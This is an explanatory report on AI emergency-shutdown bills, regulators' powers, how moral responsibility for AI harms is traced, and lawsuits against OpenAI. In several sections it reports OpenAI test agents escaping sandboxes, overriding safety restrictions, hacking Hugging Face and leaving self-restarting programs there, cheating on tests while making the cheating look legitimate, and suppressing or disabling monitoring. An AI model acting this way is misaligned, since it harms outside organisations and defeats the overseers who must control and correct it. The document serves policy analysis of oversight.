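President Trump's position has shifted. In April he said there "should be" a kill switch for AI, but did not say who would control it (Financial Express' *Donald Trump proposes a 'kill switch' for AI* (2026)). On 2 June he signed an executive order asking agencies to set up a voluntary system in which companies give the government up to 30 days' early access to powerful models. By 14 September he was playing down the need for new guardrails, even as prominent AI executives asked for more oversight (Scripps News' *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry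 leaders call for regulation* (2026)). His administration has been more willing to pressure individual companies than to support a law defining when it may do so. This gives officials flexibility, but developers can't know in advance what will lead the government to stop a model.

### Powers in Europe

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model. It can then require the provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

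The July breach was over before the Commission could have imposed a fine. The power to restrict or withdraw a model applies to models on the EU market, so it probably would not have covered OpenAI's internal research model.

National regulators have acted faster, using privacy law. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data because it saw no legal basis for collecting so much of it and no check on users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and age checks. The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered, and that more people used tools to bypass the block.

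The same authority issued an order against the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, after the company said it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone could still download its open weights. Such orders work best against a company that wants to stay in the country. They also depend on a breach of privacy law, so they would do little against a model that is dangerous for other reasons.

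### Three bills in Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act would authorize emergency orders. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would instead stop the most advanced AI development before any incident.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | Secretary of Commerce | Congress, with a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to review models |
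| Trigger | An incident on the bill's list has happened | A model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Training above 10^25 operations, or superintelligence |
| How long it lasts | No limit in the bill | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | A pause until a federal review system works, and a permanent ban on superintelligence |
| Heaviest penalty | $20 million a day for defying an order | $10 million a day per violation, and up to 10 years in prison | Up to 20 years in prison |
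| Status, December 2026 | In a House committee | In House committees | In committee in both chambers |

The AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would first require developers to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend a risky account or type of use, and shut the model down completely, so that they could obey a government order. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, says no current law guarantees that companies can do this (Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*). A company without these abilities could have to pay up to $2 million a day.

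Homeland Security could issue an order after a model interferes with a shutdown instruction, hides its abilities or actions from a monitor, escapes control, or causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. The department could choose a milder measure than a shutdown, and would have to check that the company obeyed.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department act before any harm occurs. The version introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives covers development and internal use as well as public release. Commerce could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, usually after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. It would need a written finding and a final order to keep the restriction in place. Unless the order said otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its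 outputs.

The bill would override state laws on incident reporting, outside audits and transparency about catastrophic risk. On 19 November, Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, proposed a change that would leave stricter state laws in force, but she had not published the text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

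Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the ban in companion bills. Its threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of SB 53's, so the pause would cover more models (Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*). Officials wouldn't have to recognise an emergency, which avoids many of the difficulties of emergency orders. But the pause would stop harmless work on large models along with dangerous work.

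All three bills will lapse unless they pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Representative Ted Lieu, who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, says Congress could pass it before then, and he joins the House Democratic leadership in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In September, the Senate blocked a simpler bill, Republican Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers to build systems that people can shut down.

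Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if they won (Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member votes, Democrats would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. A shutdown law in 2027 therefore needs either Trump's agreement or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

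### Applying the bills to the July breach

Neither emergency power would clearly have let officials stop OpenAI's agents in time.

| Step | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Does the bill cover the models? | Disputed for both | Yes, including internal use |
| Does testing exempt them? | Possibly | No |
| Had a trigger occurred? | Yes, loss of control, if testing doesn't exempt it | Uncertain, because the risk must be catastrophic |
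| When would a report on the 5 July alert have been due? | 20 July | 8 July |
| Was that before agents entered Hugging Face on 11 July? | No | Yes |

The Kill Switch Act is unclear about which models it covers. To be covered, a company must offer its technology to others and have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous year. If that phrase means each model separately, no model could qualify in its first year, and a research model that nobody can buy might never qualify. If it means a company's AI products in general, OpenAI would probably qualify through ChatGPT, and its internal models might then count too. Homeland Security could settle this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions within 90 days.

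The second step is to decide whether the exclusion for structured testing applies. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a "controlled environment", which no longer described the test once agents had reached the internet. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion still applied. If it didn't, the third step, showing loss of control, would be easy, because the agents had overridden safety restrictions without permission, which the bill lists as an example.

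The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is one kind of conduct the FRONTIER Act covers. The harder step for Commerce would have been finding a risk of harm above the bill's catastrophic threshold, which is the same as California's. Commerce could have argued that agents with administrator access at Hugging Face might have tampered with models that many other companies use. OpenAI could have replied that the agents' actions were aimed only at passing a test. A provisional order needs only a preliminary judgement, so Commerce might have been able to justify one once it knew about the agents' access at Hugging Face.

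Officials would also have had to learn of the problem and act on it by 10 July to keep the agents out of Hugging Face. A report filed 72 hours after the 5 July alert would have left Commerce two days to act, but it would have described a takeover of OpenAI's own software service, which is weak evidence of a risk to 50 lives. Better evidence came only after the agents were inside Hugging Face. Hugging Face's public disclosure on 16 July would not have helped, because nobody knew whose agents to stop until 20 July.

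The FRONTIER Act requires faster reports than the Kill Switch Act but sets a higher threshold for orders. Legislators could combine the 72-hour deadline with a power to impose a short, narrow pause after any loss of control, including one during a test. In July, such an order could have kept the hacking tests suspended for a week without interrupting ChatGPT.

If the proposed ban had been in force, and if both models were above its computing threshold, it would have barred OpenAI from developing them until a federal review system was ready. The government would not have needed an alert or report to stop them, but it would still have needed a way to detect secret training.

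### Orders that come too late

An order issued after an attack can still prevent a company from restarting too soon, and under the Kill Switch Act it would also force the company to preserve the model's weights and activity records for investigators. OpenAI began stopping its tests on 19 July without an order, so in that case the main benefit of one would have been outside control over the restart.

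Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, thinks policymakers should focus on compulsory monitoring instead. He says AI systems can't yet seize computers and resist being shut down, Giella reports. The July breach partly contradicts him, because agents left programs on Hugging Face's servers, and one agent said these programs could restart themselves. But the breach also supports his preference for monitoring. OpenAI could have switched off its agents at any time in early July, but did not do so because its staff did not understand what they were seeing.

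### Who would make the decision

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) argues that lawmakers have left "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would stop and when. Each bill does name an official, but that official needs people who can tell a dangerous model from an alarming demonstration. Anthropic's account of the events in June suggests that Commerce acted first and studied the evidence with the company afterwards.

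The FRONTIER Act would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire licensed outside assessors. The assessors would have to alert Commerce within 72 hours of concluding that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Assessors who already know a company's systems could judge an emergency faster than officials seeing those systems for the first time. For smaller developers, Commerce would have to rely on its own staff.

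### Political misuse

A government could use a shutdown power to punish a company it dislikes. Earlier in 2026, after Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models, Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and told federal agencies to stop using its technology. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models a few months later. The Amazon report offers another explanation for that order, but outsiders can't easily rule out a political motive when the government gives no detailed reason.

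Both bills would add safeguards that were missing in June, though each leaves a gap:

- **AI Kill Switch Act:** A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The order would apply in the meantime, and if Homeland Security didn't answer within five days, the company would lose its request.
- **FRONTIER Act:** Commerce would have to justify its order at a hearing if the developer asked for one, and couldn't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. But apart from constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final one followed. A shutdown as short as June's could begin and end without a judge examining the evidence.

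The FRONTIER Act would also stop presidents and agencies from using any other federal power to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would partly rule out the approach Commerce took in June. An official could still restrict a model by citing a different reason, such as the danger of foreign spies obtaining it.

### Hospitals, businesses and other countries

Stopping a model could hurt people who depend on it. In June, Anthropic's older models stayed available, so many customers could use those instead. The Kill Switch Act directs Homeland Security, when it writes its rules, to consider disruption to critical infrastructure and whether companies should be able to move essential work to an earlier model or a backup. Commerce could limit a FRONTIER Act order to particular users or purposes, for example by blocking hacking tasks while a hospital keeps its access.

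A narrow order works only if the developer can carry it out. The June order applied to foreigners, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic couldn't tell the two groups apart. Regulators should therefore ask developers before an emergency which users and functions they can block separately, and have them practise doing it.

Foreign competition is a reason to be cautious about halting public models. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weights model, could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 did in the Amazon report. If so, taking Fable 5 offline did little to keep that ability from attackers. The UK government made a broader version of this argument when it rejected calls for a kill switch in September. It warned that superintelligences built in the US would still "steamroll" the country (Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*).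 As with voluntary pauses, the competition argument is much weaker when a developer's own agents are doing the damage.

US orders can also alarm allies whose businesses rely on American models. According to POLITICO's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked US diplomats in July to push back on talk of an American "kill switch". Foreign customers who fear losing access without warning may choose open-weights models, which no government can switch off. Published criteria and a fixed end date for each order would reduce that fear but could not remove it, because a US official would still decide whether a foreign hospital could use its software.

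## Tracing responsibility when many people contributed

Before OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face in July 2026, several groups of OpenAI staff had each seen warning signs, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board or understand why it mattered. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this kind of difficulty the problem of many hands. When many people's actions lead to harm, each person may have contributed so little, or so unknowingly, that nobody seems responsible for the whole.

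*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* argues that such gaps come from how organisations delegate, not from complexity itself. The July breach fits that view quite well. If OpenAI had made one person responsible for collecting every warning about its hacking tests, that person could not have claimed not to know about the message board.

### Four tests of responsibility

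Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* describes a US retailer where an employee used AI to automate customer emails. Because of a mistake in the instructions, the system sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours. Each of the four common tests for assigning responsibility could lead to someone different in this case.

| Test | Question | Likely answer at the retailer |
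|---|---|---|
| Causing | Whose action led to the harm? | The employee who wrote the instructions |
| Foreseeing | Who knew, or should have known, that this kind of harm could happen? | Managers or technical staff who knew that agents act on faulty instructions |
| Being able to prevent | Who could have stopped it at a reasonable cost? | Whoever let the system send thousands of emails without a check |
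| Benefiting | Who gained from taking the risk? | The retailer, which saved staff time |

A test of responsibility based on causation alone includes too many people. The employee's mistake was necessary for the emails to go out, but so was the work of the engineers who built the model.

Foreseeability narrows the list of contributors who are responsible. *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (Blog of the APA, 2025) points out that companies already know that chatbots make things up and that AI systems struggle in unfamiliar conditions. So they have a duty to watch for such failures, even if they can't explain a particular output. The test has to include what people *should* have known, because otherwise it rewards those who avoid finding out.

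Someone trying to prevent a repeat often cares most about who could have prevented the harm, though hindsight makes prevention look easier than it was. Benefiting from a risk is weak evidence of fault, because a shareholder may profit from a risk without knowing about it. Benefit is a better reason to make a company repair the damage, since otherwise the company keeps the savings from automation while its customers bear the losses.

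### Hilbert's five layers

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) divides the human choices behind an AI system into five layers. The last column of the table below applies them to the July breach.

| Layer | Human choice | Who usually makes it | The July breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | What the system learns to optimise | Investors and the developer | OpenAI chose what to reward in training |
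| 1. Training | The data, design and feedback that shape its behaviour | The developer | OpenAI trained the agents, in certain cases to collaborate |
| 2. Deployment | The setting, the safeguards and who has access | The company that puts it to use | OpenAI turned off some safeguards and relied on sandboxes |
| 3. User instruction | The task and the wording of the prompt | The user | OpenAI told the agents to attack assigned targets |
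| 4. Continuing care | Watching for harm and correcting it | Users and operators | OpenAI staff saw warnings and let the tests continue |

At each layer, Hilbert asks whether the party's choice was really its own, whether it foreseeably caused the harm, and how much responsibility the party should bear. That share depends little on benefit, but grows with how specifically the party intended the output and with what it knew or should have known.

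Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The maker of an ordinary die doesn't choose the rolls but knows that five sixes in a row should come up about once in 7,776 attempts. If that sequence caused damage, the maker could not call it unforeseeable, although a clear warning might shift some responsibility to the person rolling. Even rare events become likely over many attempts, so a developer that ran 30,000 independent agents, each with a 1 in 7,776 chance of attacking an outsider, should expect about four attacks.

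The philosopher Andreas Matthias took a different view in 2004, arguing that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". As 4TU explains, responsibility requires knowledge and control, and people can't fully predict or control a machine that learns. Hilbert's answer works well when a developer could foresee the general kind of harm, but less well when nobody could. Nearly every harm has human choices behind it, so an unbroken chain of choices doesn't show that anyone deserves much blame. The problem of many hands remains if each person's share of the blame is tiny.

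Hilbert discloses in the paper that he has given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI. That is a reason to check his examples carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### Where the layers leave a dispute

OpenAI can't easily blame its agents, because it made the main choices at all five layers. The evidence is clearest for deployment and continuing care. OpenAI deliberately turned off safeguards, and after agents reached the internet in May, it could foresee another escape. It may not have foreseen that hundreds of agents would cooperate, but Hilbert requires only that the general category of harm was foreseeable.

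But because one company made all these choices, the layers are little help in dividing responsibility inside it. That depends on which employees knew about the earlier warnings and had the authority to stop the tests. A responder who advised continuing on 27 June made a mistake that turned out to be serious, but an executive who left responders without clear rules for stopping a test may bear more responsibility, even without having seen the alert.

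The layers also leave out people who did not shape the AI system. The agents exploited a flaw in software made by JFrog, and the creators of the hacking test included impossible tasks, which gave agents a reason to cheat. Hilbert's question about causation could cover these parties, but none of his layers describes what they did.

Responsibility for training is the most uncertain. Hilbert writes that the AI system hacked another company because that was the fastest way to score well. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' main aim was to make their cheating look legitimate. That aim could point to a fault in what OpenAI rewarded during training, which the outside investigators did not examine.

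Hilbert is also unclear about who owes continuing care. His table assigns it to users and operators, but elsewhere he argues that AI developers need a strong duty of care after deployment. The difference didn't matter in July, when OpenAI was both the developer and the operator. If a customer had been running the agents, the difference could determine whether the customer or OpenAI should have been watching them.

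### The moral crumple zone

People often blame whoever was closest to an accident. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had limited control over it. Blaming the operator protects the technology and the company that built it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

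On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to take over if the car made a mistake, but was looking at a phone. The NTSB investigated and named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators poorly and done too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. It traced all three failings to Uber's inadequate safety culture.

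Several of Uber's decisions had made the operator's attention more important. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the test system was driving, and had cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

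An Arizona prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the next year. In 2023 Vasquez, the only person charged, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, so Vasquez was not simply a scapegoat. But Uber had given one person a job that people predictably do badly, then rarely checked how that person was doing it. Vasquez and Uber can both be responsible. The prosecution dealt only with the operator, and punishing an operator does not fix the software or the staffing.

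An office worker who approves an AI system's decisions can end up in the same position. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Daria Hvizdalova of the software company Make says that if people approve 99% of what an AI system proposes, their approval is probably a rubber stamp. A high approval rate could also mean the proposals are good, so a company should insert deliberate errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Reviewers also need permission to disagree, and enough time and information to do so.

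Companies may point to human reviewers when someone challenges a decision. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that the US health insurer UnitedHealth used an AI tool to deny care that doctors had approved. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and maintains that human reviewers made every coverage decision. Even if they did, that wouldn't show how free they were to reject the tool's advice.

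### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Sources disagree about how many people died. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* gives Bloomberg's figure of 123 children and a UN-backed fact-finding mission's figure of more than 150 people. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* gives Iranian state media's figure of 168 children and 14 adults. Santoro's *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?* (2026) puts the total at 165. Some sources count only children, but that doesn't explain the whole difference, because the two counts of children differ by 45.

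The Minab school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the US targeting database still listed the site as military. An analyst reportedly noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*.

Santoro considers this a failure of information, not of AI, because a person consulting the same database would have reached the same conclusion. He therefore holds the people who maintained and verified the data accountable. He is right that bad data and a faulty model need different fixes, but other people also had chances to prevent the strike. Cohen reports that senior commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence was severely out of date because they were rushing to provide targets. Bloomberg's sources said that the administration's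 order for an overwhelming assault had left less time for checks, and that the military had cut its civilian-protection staff.

They also said that some military personnel had relied too heavily on Palantir's Maven Smart System, expecting it to flag outdated intelligence. Maven combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, and can suggest targets. According to Hindustan Times, Palantir says that it was not responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in it, and that nothing shows its software caused the mistake. After the strike, Palantir built tools to recheck intelligence. That suggests such a check was possible, but not that Palantir had promised one. Palantir's share of responsibility therefore depends partly on what it had told the military Maven could do.

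The role of Anthropic's Claude is even less certain. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude was part of Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a smaller role, in which Claude scans and summarises documents. Albergotti's sources, including former military officials, say the compound was probably on a list the military had compiled over decades. If so, Claude may have had nothing to do with choosing it. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web).

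Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, also says that humans make the final decisions about targets. Investigators can tell from this who approved the strike, but not whether those people had a realistic chance of spotting the mistake. The UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The US denies this, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*.

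### What a finding about Minab would require

A finding about responsibility has to connect particular people to particular decisions, and establish what they knew and what they could have done instead. For Minab, investigators would need at least:

- the database's edit history and the analyst's 2019 note, to learn who could have corrected the entry
- the warnings that commanders received, and their reasons for going ahead
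- Maven's logs for this target, along with Palantir's contract and training materials
- anything Claude read or wrote about the site
- the time and staff available for each check

They would then have to ask, for each decision, whether a different one would have stopped the strike. For example, if commanders would have ignored an alert from Maven, as they ignored the database warnings, the missing alert made little difference.

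The officer leading the Pentagon's investigation reportedly submitted a first version of the report in April, but Central Command kept it. By early July, nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. Cohen's sources said this review could have provided evidence about fault. A US official told him the investigation was meant to replace it. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November. President Trump has said he doesn't think there can be a conclusive report. Some questions may have no answer, but the military and its contractors should hold most of the records listed above.

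### Who managers think should answer

Many companies have not decided who would answer for an AI agent's mistake. In a survey of more than 1,000 business leaders that the Wharton School published in October 2026, about a quarter said the employee using the agent should answer for a serious error, another quarter said that employee's manager, and a similar share said the company's risk team. About 10% named the AI vendor and another 10% were unsure, Entrepreneur reports. These shares add up to about 95%, which suggests that each person gave one answer, though some may have thought several parties should share responsibility.

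Jeremy Korst, a co-author of the study, said that when he asked senior leaders this question, the most common response was that they had never thought about it, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*

*Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA* (UAI Notícias, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 1,001 US technology executives. Three in four expected their company's IT leaders to take the blame when AI agents fail, more than twice the share who expected the vendor to take it. Yet business units and individual employees deploy a third of agents without IT's oversight, so IT leaders could become a moral crumple zone too. Workato, which paid for the survey, sells software for controlling AI agents and so has an interest in such worries. Both surveys covered people inside companies, so they don't show whom victims or the wider public would blame.

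A company can assign much of the responsibility for an AI system before anything goes wrong. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* recommends that hospitals name, before they use an AI system, who is responsible for its development, integration, local testing, monitoring, incident reviews and staff training, and who may suspend it. Other organisations could do the same. Each person named needs real authority over their part, so that they aren't blamed for problems they had no power to prevent.

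## Holding companies to account in court

A court decides whether one party has proved every element of a particular legal claim against another, which is a narrower question than who was responsible for an incident. A company may therefore win its case even if it deserves most of the moral blame, or lose under product liability law even if it wasn't careless. By early December 2026, at least ten US states had sued OpenAI, and none of their cases had produced a verdict.

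### Six legal routes

| Route | Who usually sues | What they must prove | What they can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The person harmed | The company failed to take reasonable care and so caused harm of a kind it could foresee | Compensation, plus punitive damages for extreme misconduct |
| Product liability | The person harmed | A defect or a missing warning caused the harm, even if the company was careful | The same |
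| Consumer protection | A state attorney general | The company's business practices were unfair or deceptive | Penalties, repayment and an order to change |
| Public nuisance | A state or city | The company unreasonably interfered with something the whole public has a right to, such as safety | An order to end the nuisance, and often money to repair the damage |
| Breach of a frontier AI law | A state attorney general | The company failed in a specific duty, such as following its own safety framework | Penalties |
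| Criminal charges | A prosecutor | Someone committed a crime, beyond reasonable doubt, usually with intent or recklessness | Fines, and prison for individuals |

Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI was negligent, because agents had already escaped in May and OpenAI could foresee another escape. But US courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. A product liability claim would be harder still, since OpenAI never sold the research model behind most of the attack. Criminal charges look weakest, because the main federal computer crime law punishes people who intentionally enter a system without permission, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack.

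Prosecutors have not ruled out criminal charges. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said all criminal laws apply to AI companies, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025). Florida has begun a criminal inquiry into whether ChatGPT played a part in a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. OpenAI denies any connection.

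Private plaintiffs can also use criminal law in civil cases, where they only have to show that their claims are more likely true than not. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists four cases that rely on negligence per se, the rule that breaking a safety law can itself establish carelessness. In all four, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI broke California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. Their main difficulty may be proving that OpenAI acted deliberately, because a chatbot's replies don't show what anyone at the company intended.

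### California's case

California's suit against OpenAI of 16 November 2026 was the first by a state specifically over the cyberattacks, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. Its first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems. In one alleged example, OpenAI models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, International Business Times UK reports.

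To prove deception, the state has to compare OpenAI's assurances with what it was doing at the time. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight of its tests while missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. According to the Associated Press, he also cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. That report is damaging evidence about safety but weaker evidence of deception, because OpenAI published the finding itself.

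The second claim is public nuisance. California argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. Courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. Three paint companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million after California judges held them liable for promoting lead paint for homes despite knowing its dangers. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment over opioid marketing because it thought nuisance law was the wrong way to regulate products. In both cases many people had already suffered harm, while California's case against OpenAI depends much more on harm that might happen later.

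The state alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). It also relies on the 80-plus losses of control that it says OpenAI reported. These help show that OpenAI knew of the problem, depending on when each happened.

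California also accuses OpenAI of hindering its inquiry. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state also alleges OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general. A judge could settle much of this by comparing the subpoenas with what OpenAI handed over. The lawsuit also gives the state a stronger way to get the information it still wants, because a court can order a defendant to produce documents and make its staff testify.

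OpenAI's main public reply is that California has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic and Meta did have similar incidents, and an order against OpenAI alone would leave its competitors free to test as before. But this is a weak legal defence, because common practice in an industry is only evidence of what is reasonable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking weather radios even though most tugs had none. The reply may even help the state, because OpenAI could foresee a danger that the whole industry knew about.

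### What $2,500 per violation adds up to

The state wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. It has named two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, so a violation would cost $5,000 if the court held both responsible. The total depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation. The number of people in the last row below is invented.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Total for two defendants |
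|---|---|---|
| A loss of control that OpenAI reported to the state | 80 | $400,000 |
| An agent that joined the attack on Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
| A recorded action in that attack | 17,600 | $88 million |
| A Californian who received a misleading statement about safety | 1 million | $5 billion |

California courts have no single rule for counting violations. In 1973 the state's Supreme Court counted one violation per victim in a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales. In 2022 an appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted each marketing communication as a violation and set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, so the $302 million represents about 240,000 violations. Judges must consider how serious and deliberate the misconduct was and what the defendant can afford,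 so a total of $5 billion is unlikely even if the state could prove a million violations.

The lower totals are trivial for OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) puts the company's value at more than $850 billion, and $88 million is about 0.01% of that. The $400,000 in the first row is roughly what OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research in free computing credits for their investigation. The deception claim could cost OpenAI far more than the breach.

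A court order may matter more than the penalty. California wants an order requiring OpenAI to use monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI has already promised both, but it can change its own policies at any time. If it broke a court order, the judge could hold it in contempt. The judge could set results that OpenAI must achieve, such as stopping a test within 30 minutes of a serious alert, and appoint an outside expert to check. OpenAI could dispute the meaning of a vaguer order to "test safely", and an order to use one particular monitoring tool might be out of date within months.

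Courts can act quickly when the request is narrow. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. A San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked and to hand over his chat logs within about a week (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). Asking a court to make a company redesign how it tests its models is a much bigger request, and a judge would probably want to hear from experts first.

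California also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. Those profits would be hard to calculate, because OpenAI never sold the main model in the breach. The state would have to show that unsafe testing helped OpenAI release other products sooner or more cheaply.

### Other governments' suits

Three other sets of government lawsuits concern what ChatGPT told its users. They contain allegations that no court has yet tested at trial.

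| Government | Filed in 2026 | Main allegations | What it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 1 June | OpenAI marketed a defective chatbot as safe, and it encouraged suicide and helped mass shooters | Up to $10,000 per wilful violation, damages and changes to ChatGPT |
| British Columbia | 21 September | OpenAI knew that a future school shooter was dangerous and did not warn police | The cost of a new school, punitive damages and safety changes |
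| Eight US states, separately | 14 October | OpenAI misled users about safety, and ChatGPT reinforced delusions and helped people plan violence | Penalties, damages, changes to ChatGPT and limits on self-improving models |

Florida's suit names Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in nine of its ten counts. Executives aren't normally liable for their company's wrongs, but a court can hold them liable for those they personally took part in. Florida alleges that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model, and that OpenAI evaluated it in one week instead of several months. Much of the support for these allegations comes from press reports and statements by former employees. Florida would need those employees to testify, or documents that confirm their accounts.

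In its product liability claim, Florida also argues that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh its benefits partly because OpenAI itself has warned that AI could end humanity. A jury may find those warnings persuasive as evidence of what OpenAI knew. But the state must also show that a defect caused actual injuries in Florida, and it cannot do that by citing a risk of extinction that has not injured anyone.

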